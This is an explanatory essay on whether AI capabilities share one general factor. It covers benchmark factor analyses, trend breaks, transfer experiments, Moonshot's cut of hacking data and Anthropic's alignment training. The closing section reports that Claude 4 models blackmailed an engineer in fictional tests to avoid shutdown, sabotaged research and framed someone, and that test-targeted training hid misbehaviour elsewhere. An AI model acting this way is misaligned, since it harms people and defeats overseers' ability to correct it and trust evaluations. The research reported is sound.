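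In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard answered individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six structures, including one general ability, six separate abilities and several combinations. The best structure overall had a general factor plus a smaller, independent factor for each benchmark.

To check this, they predicted answers they had left out of the analysis and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The preferred structure scored 0.95 and a general factor alone scored 0.90. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it could not explain why performance on different benchmarks was linked. A more flexible structure reproduced the links between questions best but scored only 0.77 on the new answers, probably because it had fitted noise.

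The general factor rose strongly and reliably with model size. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro also rose, which suggests that larger models gain knowledge beyond their general improvement. Size had little effect on the factors specific to GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. The factor for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, depended mainly on how developers had tuned the model after its initial training.

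Some of that tuning may have weakened other abilities. Models set up for chat did much better on IFEval's own factor but worse on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. If this result holds up, it is direct evidence of more than one dimension, because a change that affected only a single ability could not raise one score and lower another. But chat tuning was linked much less consistently to MuSR than to IFEval, and models tuned for chat may differ from the rest in other ways.

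*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), a much earlier study, reported a similar result. Training models to follow instructions correlated at 0.44 with reasoning but at −0.50 with predicting the next word of ordinary text. The loss in prediction is unsurprising, since such training moves models away from imitating ordinary text. It shows that one ability can weaken while another improves when developers stop training for the first, though few users would notice this particular loss.

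Even a strong general factor is a poor guide to which model is best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by their general factor, adjusted for differences in tuning and submitter, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The overall order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

These studies report anything from one factor to eight, although many of them use similar tests.

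| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 3 |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 5 |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | questions from 6 benchmarks | 1 general, 6 specific |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 1 |

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the highest number of dimensions. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, they tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight skills, including general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Tests with the same format can belong to different skills. TriviaQA and GPQA both consist of questions and answers, but TriviaQA belongs mainly with reading long documents and GPQA with graduate-level reasoning.

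Part of the difference comes from the rule for how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues added factors until together they explained 85% of the variation, and also required each factor to explain more than a single test would by itself. In Zhu's data, an 85% rule alone would keep two components, while the comparison with random data kept one.

Analysts can also describe the same data in different ways. For example, they can report a model's mathematics and coding scores separately or as an average and a difference, and both versions contain the same information. Maimon and colleagues chose a method that makes the skills uncorrelated, so what the tasks have in common is spread across the eight skills instead of appearing as a general factor. Finding eight skills this way doesn't contradict studies that find one large factor.

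The eight skills were fairly stable, and changed little when Maimon and colleagues removed any one task or a random 30% of the models. When they used only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. But some of the eight were only weakly related to the tasks. The highest loading of any task on "social and ethical judgement" was 0.38, which means the skill explained only 14% of that task's variation.

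The skill profiles show differences that an overall score hides. Two models had very different strengths but nearly equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. However, a plain average of the original task scores predicted Arena ratings better than an average of the eight skills, with correlations of about 0.86 and 0.73 across 13 models.

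The factors a study finds depend as much on the choice of tests as on the method. Burnell and colleagues found a factor for language modelling because they included four tests of it. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 5,055 models on 858 questions and names three factors: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The last comes mainly from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular myths, and would probably vanish without it. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in ten standard benchmarks and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

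The results of factor analysis also depend on which models are studied. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who develop AI evaluations, explains that the method can detect an ability only if models differ in it, so it misses any ability that every model has or every model lacks. In case B of the five-ability model, memory works less than 2% of the time until year 3, so a study of AI models from the first three years would hardly detect it, even though memory determines when AI can do the whole job. The share of variation that an ability explains today is therefore a poor guide to how much it will matter later.

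Models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the team also argues that these claims are inconsistent. Factors describe how models differ from one another, while jaggedness compares models with people.

The team's own method, ADeLe, avoids some of these problems by starting with a list of 18 abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Raters score how much of each ability a question requires, and a model's answers then show how demanding a question it can handle. The results depend less on which other models are in the study. The team used them to predict which questions 15 models would get right on unfamiliar tasks, and the predictions scored between about 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. But the team still chose the list of abilities, and good predictions don't show that each ability has a separate cause.

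### Adding people to the data

Comparing models only with each other can hide a large difference between models and people. Here are invented scores for three models and an average person:

| Test-taker | Visual puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% |
| Model C | 30% | 90% |
| Average person | 95% | 25% |

Among the models, the two tests correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to describe each model. Including the person lowers the correlation to −0.67. No single ranking then fits both tests, because the person ranks first on puzzles and last on science.

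Real scores have the same problem. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles, but educated people without specialist training score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Experts score 81.2% on it, and the best AI model scores 94.6%. This contrast doesn't affect the ordinary ECI because it ranks only AI models.

A 2026 extension of the ECI includes nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts, and estimates four abilities for each test-taker. These abilities cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that require many actions, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and the ECI's S-shaped curve converts the weighted sum into an expected score.

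This formula lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. A version closer to the five-ability model, in which a test requires all the relevant abilities at once, did not produce a stable answer. This doesn't show that strong abilities make up for weak ones in real jobs, because most benchmarks are much shorter and narrower than jobs.

The four-ability index predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than a single index did, but its details depend partly on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each test-taker. Without added assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. They agreed only when the analysis included the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the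 other six.

In most runs, the best models in August 2026 were ahead of every human group in science, ahead of average people but behind experts on abstract puzzles, and about level with skilled generalists on long tasks. In the other four, they were still behind average people on the puzzles. People also appeared to lead on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had run those tests on the newest models.

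A single underlying ability could take AI past human level at different times in different fields, so these differences don't show that AI's abilities have separate causes. In the invented table, one cause could be improving the models at both tests, and they would still pass the average person in science long before puzzles.

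## Records of progress over time

To tell whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps, researchers need scores from more than one date. They plot the best results by date and look for breaks in the trend. A break can be a jump in level, after which progress returns to its old pace, or a change in slope, after which progress continues at a faster pace.

A sharp jump in an index and a change in its slope are hard to tell apart at first, but the change in slope soon matters more. Suppose an index normally gains 6 points a year. If it jumps 8 points in January and then returns to its old pace, it will be 14 points higher by the end of the year. It will also be 14 points higher if its pace rises to 14 points a year instead. After another year, the index that jumped will have gained 20 points in all, and the one that sped up will have gained 28.

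### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about sharp jumps concerned jumps as models get larger, rather than jumps over time. In the 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their dozens of examples included three-digit addition and unscrambling words. Models scored close to zero or to random guessing until they reached a certain amount of training computation, then scored far better. If dangerous abilities emerged in the same way, developers would get little warning.

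Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Tests often give full marks for a perfect answer and nothing for a nearly perfect one. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Success at the whole task |
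|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by 15 points each time. Going from 50% to 65% adds about one point to the success rate on whole tasks, while going from 80% to 95% adds 49. At 50% accuracy, the model would most likely fail all 100 tasks in a test of that size, so it would seem to lack the ability even if its accuracy per step had been rising steadily.

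Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the scores then improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

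Wei and colleagues had considered in their own paper whether all-or-nothing scoring explained the sudden jumps. They thought the explanation incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get nearly right. All-or-nothing scores can still be the ones that matter, even though a sudden change in them isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A program that almost works may be useless, so a surge in working programs makes a real difference to the people who use them.

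A smooth measure doesn't automatically provide a warning either. To predict the surge in the ten-step task, a developer would need to know that accuracy per step was the right measure and that the task had ten steps. The smooth measure is much easier to find after the surge.

### The general index

The clearest break in the ECI came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 among reasoning models.

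There may also have been a jump in level. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for ordinary models was at 132.6, a gap of about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. However, o1-mini's score of 136.6 would not have shown a change by itself, because Epoch AI's 90% range for the next ordinary record-setter reached almost 138 on that date. Three months later, the full version of o1 scored 142.7, which was well outside the range and about 16 months ahead of the old trend. The break was real but small compared with the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in other technologies.

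Every record-setting reasoning model has stayed within the 90% range around the newer line. This is partly because Epoch AI calculated the range from the same models. A model could also be three or four months ahead of the trend without leaving the range. Still, no release since o1 looks like a large jump on this index.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising 90% faster, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. April is five months before the first reasoning model, the likely cause of the change. One possible reason for the early date is that a method that allows a change of slope but no jump in level could place the change before the jump. The two lines from the newer analysis, for example, cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards.

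The industry-wide record also combines companies whose pace changed at different times. A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, whose models set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores broadly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

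The same comment suggests that both companies sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If so, the same kind of improvement reached the two companies at different times.

Analysts also disagree about the shape of Anthropic's change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. dprkay accepts that a jump alone does not fit. With so few models, a change of slope alone and a jump combined with a smaller change of slope fit the data about equally well.

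### Time horizons

The time horizons METR measures have also grown faster in recent years, though how much faster depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With steady exponential growth, the starting date would make little difference. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

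Part of the acceleration comes from a change in the tasks. For the January 2026 update, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. This lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This steepened the trend, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

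ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that scales all the human times equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, horizons of one and two hours become two and four, which is still a doubling.

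An error in METR's task times that grew with the length of the task would distort the measured growth of time horizons. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than its figures suggest, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to.

The largest recent gain looks less like a jump once the margin of error is included. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours for Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. A doubling time of 89 days would have produced a horizon of nearly 9 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the result is compatible with the trend, but also with a jump several times larger than the one measured. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time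 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the record is least informative about the most capable models.

A single horizon also does not show how much a model's results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths. If a field's horizons are 100 times shorter than those in software and also double every 3.6 months, that field is about two years behind.

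### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks and time horizons measure finished models. Another record, pretraining loss, comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

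In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same text from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after. The acceleration was unexpected, because the usual relationship between loss and computing power implies that improvement should slow.

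Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that loss has fallen four to ten times as fast as before, depending on the fit, but that two general indices, the ECI and METR's own, show no break when the decline sped up. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as the reasoning they write out before an answer. Benchmark scores can rise because models get better at this, even if their loss barely changes.

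The 2024 break supports this explanation. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released 11 months later. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, a gap equal to more than three years of progress at the pace of ordinary models. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this later stage of training does not affect pretraining loss.

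Progress sped up in 2024 by one measure and in 2026 by the other. At least two things were improving separately, and an outsider following only one record would have missed an acceleration. This counts against treating AI progress as the growth of a single quantity. The resulting abilities may still not be separate, because better prediction and better use of intermediate steps could both contribute to one general ability.

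The cause of the 2026 acceleration is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining, so much of the fall in loss was OpenAI catching up.

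Anthropic's figures give this account some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. According to Techkoll, METR cautions that the two companies measured loss on different text, so their curves are not directly comparable. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up.

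### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Progress in mathematics came in a much more visible burst. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the speeds in these equations become infinite. In November, Terence Tao described a proof that this can happen without any outside force, by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who relied heavily on AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

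On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, open since the late 1970s, was whether certain quantities that are easy to define need impractically many additions and multiplications to compute. The next day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that OpenAI had published a method this fast in October and had now proved that no method can do better. In early December, Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had also disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

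The matrix result can be measured in years of progress at earlier rates, as AI Impacts does for other technologies. The best known exponent fell from 3 in 1969 to about 2.371 in 2024. At that average rate, the further fall to 2.25 would have taken about 11 years. But most of that progress came before 1990, and between 1990 and 2024 the exponent fell by only about 0.004. At that slower rate, the fall to 2.25 would have taken nearly a thousand years. By either calculation, the result was a sharp jump in what people knew about matrix multiplication.

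This doesn't show that AI's mathematical ability jumped equally sharply. A proof is all-or-nothing, like the ten-step task, so an AI that gets most of the way through a famous problem still hasn't solved it. If several famous problems are about equally hard for AI, it could become able to solve them all within the same few months, even if it improved steadily.

The amount of effort changed too. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a century of continuous work by one agent. Suppose each agent works alone and has a 0.001% chance of finding a proof. Ten thousand agents then have about a 10% chance of finding at least one proof. If each agent's chance rises to 0.01%, the group's chance rises to 63%. An ordinary benchmark with a few hundred problems could not detect such a small change in a single agent. Using many agents in this way only works for tasks whose results are easy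 to check.

The general indices gave no specific warning of these autumn results. On Epoch AI's index, the ECI, Claude Fable 5 held the record from June until at least mid-August 2026, when it was about two points below the trend line. Even a perfect forecast of the ECI wouldn't have shown when the proofs would come. The index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that partly succeed at it, so if every model scores zero on a set of unsolved problems, it can't show whether they are slightly or far beyond the best model.

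Pretraining loss might have been a better sign, because it began to fall faster about seven months before the Navier–Stokes result. gw guesses that the model behind that result was GPT-6.2 Astra or one that shared its pretraining. But OpenAI published its loss figures only in late November, so outsiders could not have used them. The figures would also have indicated better models in general, not better mathematics in particular.

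The burst was also narrower than a sharp left turn would be, since models were still poor at designing new AI evaluations that November. But a jump could spread to other fields where results are easy to check. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a similar burst of discoveries in AI training methods could come as early as 2027.

### Forecasts that missed

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with a time horizon of possibly eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Horizons had been growing perhaps 50% faster than their historical rate, but without very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4.

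Cotra then underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. METR's set included 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

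Cotra's January forecast could have been too low without any jump. Here is what different doubling times imply for the end of 2026, starting from a horizon of 5 hours in late November 2025:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 42 hours |
| 3.6 months | 64 hours |
| 89 days | 114 hours |

Only the original doubling time of seven months gives a result within Cotra's January range. The March guess fits the fastest of these rates. Because the growth is exponential, a modest error in the growth rate becomes a sixfold difference in little more than a year, which would feel like a jump to someone who expected the old rate.

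Forecasts based on benchmarks may still be too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the horizons that analysts infer from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, so the gap was widening. These findings are compatible with Cotra's, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work inside a company is much messier.

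Cotra also describes how steady growth could lead to a sudden gain. A one-hour programming task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller parts. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a project of any size among the others, so its length would no longer be a limit. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. That is about 350 hours of work, or roughly two more doublings after 80. But Cotra thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

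## Training experiments on what carries over

Experiments can directly test whether improving one ability improves others, which benchmark scores alone cannot show. Researchers train one copy of a model on a single skill, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on skills the training did not cover. The copies have the same size, release date and earlier training, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores.

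When training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on another, researchers call this "transfer". Training on mathematics would improve performance on every other kind of task if models had only one underlying ability, and on none of them if their abilities were fully separate.

### From mathematics to other fields

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, and mathematics suits it because a program can check the final answer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion adjustable values. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by different methods. One copy practised solving the problems and got a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by imitation, copying worked solutions from a larger model. These are some of the scores, in per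 cent:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13 | 52 | 56 |
| Difficult science (GPQA Diamond) | 43 | 56 | 58 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 30 | 22 | 41 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 11 | 69 | 65 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 38 | 35 | 40 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10 | 2 | 28 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69 | 42 | 70 |

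Reinforcement learning in mathematics raised the science score by 15 points and the programming score by 11, but the score on medical questions by only 3 and on following instructions by 1. The large gains in planning and in questions about a passage may have little to do with reasoning. The original model could already follow many instructions, but it had no training as an assistant, and it scored 10% on questions about a passage included in the prompt, which suggests that many of its answers were in the wrong format. Learning the expected format would have raised such scores even if the model's reasoning had not improved.

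This affects the study's main measure, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the relative gain in mathematics. For the four tests that need little reasoning, this ratio was 29%. Without the questions about a passage, it would have been about 5%.

The results of the copy that learned by imitation are harder to explain with a single ability. Its average on four mathematics tests rose from 28% to 50%, close to the other copy's 54%, but it got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. If one ability produced all the scores, two copies about equally good at mathematics should have been about equally good at the rest.

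Huan and colleagues also found that, on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal activity less than half as much as imitation did. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed many words that had nothing to do with the problem. So reinforcement learning may do better in other fields partly because it does less damage to the model's abilities there.

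*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), by Yang Chen and colleagues at Nvidia, avoids some of the problem with answer formats because its models could already reason at length before the experiment. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition by 14.6 points and its programming score by 6.8. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 17.2 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming. Programming therefore seems to have gained between a third and a half as much as mathematics, although points on different tests aren't equivalent.

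### Where transfer stops

Mathematics and programming are fairly similar, and models see a lot of both in their first stage of training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected 3,000 problems in each of six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and simulation, which mostly meant predicting a program's output without running it. They trained a separate copy of each of two Qwen2.5 models on each field, and another copy of each model on all six.

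Models improved noticeably at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained in another field, but they improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks unless they were trained on those directly. Within mathematics and programming, training in other fields raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

Logic puzzles show how large the gap can be. In a "zebra puzzle", the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns. Cheng and colleagues compared their final 7-billion-parameter model with two that other groups had trained on mathematics from the same starting point:

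| Main practice | Mathematics (MATH500) | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 81% | 1% |
| Mathematics (SimpleRL) | 87% | 1% |
| All six fields | 77% | 39% |

This comparison is less well controlled than the experiment with 3,000 problems per field, because the three models had different amounts of practice. But the mathematics models were excellent at mathematics and still gained almost nothing on a puzzle that also requires careful deduction. The 32-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern: the mathematics models scored about 1%, and the model trained on everything scored about 45%.

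Cheng and colleagues suspect that fields differ because of the data used in the models' first stage of training. For the Qwen models, this data included a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so practice in almost anything could bring this knowledge out. It included few zebra puzzles, so the models had to learn that skill from scratch.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, supports this explanation. They rewarded a Qwen model's answers at random, and its score on MATH500 still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other families of models gained much less. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Practising programming may improve a Qwen model's mathematics in the same way, without teaching it any new mathematics.

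Giving models many attempts at each problem provides another check. Cheng and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter model was better than the original at solving competition mathematics problems on the first attempt, but with 64 attempts per problem, the original was just as likely to succeed at least once. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. However, the trained model could also solve zebra puzzles that seemed beyond the original even with many attempts, which looks more like a new skill.

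A training method that brings out existing knowledge could therefore produce a broad jump by improving models' performance in many familiar fields at once. The switch to reasoning models in 2024 may have been partly a jump of this kind. But the breadth of such a jump would depend on what models had already learned, and fields that were rare in their earlier training would need separate work.

Training that improves performance in one field can also hurt it in another. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The hard problems raised the score on competition mathematics from 16% to 22%, but lowered the score on simple programming tasks from 82% to 73%. Programming accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps of training. However, the copy trained on all six fields did about as well in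 each as the specialised copies, so training on other fields did not generally hurt performance.

These models were much smaller than leading ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) also points out that earlier transfer studies did not let models use tools during training. An agent that learns to search, run programs and check the results might transfer more of what it learns to new fields than a model that learns only to write out solutions.

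Researchers can also change a model's abilities without training it. Each layer of a network amplifies some patterns of activity more than others. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, exaggerated or reduced these differences in five open models. Strong exaggeration tended to harm language understanding and deduction more than factual knowledge. Reducing the differences raised one model's score on school arithmetic from 32% to 55% when it answered without written reasoning, but barely changed its science score. These uneven effects are consistent with the models having partly separate abilities, though a single ability could also produce them if some tests were more sensitive to damage than others.

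### Removing the hacking data

Another way to study transfer is to leave a skill out of training and see how much of it the model acquires anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills.

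Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which gave a model a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a real security flaw. The model had three attempts to exploit the flaw to run its own commands. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the hacking material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%.

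Hacking ability rose by 57 points with the material and by 48 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. This comparison slightly understates the material's importance, because scores have less room to rise as they approach 100%. On the log-odds scale, which adjusts for this, about three-quarters of the improvement remained. Removing the material also doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

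Even so, the comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from ordinary programming practice. Finding a bug to fix it requires much the same understanding as finding one to exploit it, and both take patience over many steps. Moonshot had instead attributed the steady rise in hacking ability during the later stages of training to security material in its text and practice tasks.

The comparison can't show how general the shared ability is. Maier explains that the new model builds on Kimi K3, which had presumably already read about security, so the later practice may only have brought out existing knowledge. Some relevant material probably also got past the filter, since ordinary discussions of bugs contain a lot of information about security. Programming and hacking are also closely related. Repeating the experiment with two distant fields, such as programming and biology, would give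 much better evidence of whether AI has a single core ability.

### Teaching good conduct

Experiments on alignment follow the same logic. Developers train a model to behave well in one setting, then observe how it behaves in another.

Anthropic did this because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations. That training had been enough when models mostly chatted with people, but it did not prepare models to act independently with tools.

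Kutasov and colleagues think that in such unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often in one test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often each misbehaved in three fictional situations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

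| Training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice dataset resembled the tests least but improved behaviour the most for its size. In its examples, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the model then behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial, and most of the improvement came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written description of its values. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

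Training a model on cases like the test was a much less reliable way to improve its conduct in general. It reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate, broader set of audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it directly on situations like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. If developers have trained a model on the test, it can therefore score well and still misbehave elsewhere.

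Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's values and on fiction about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

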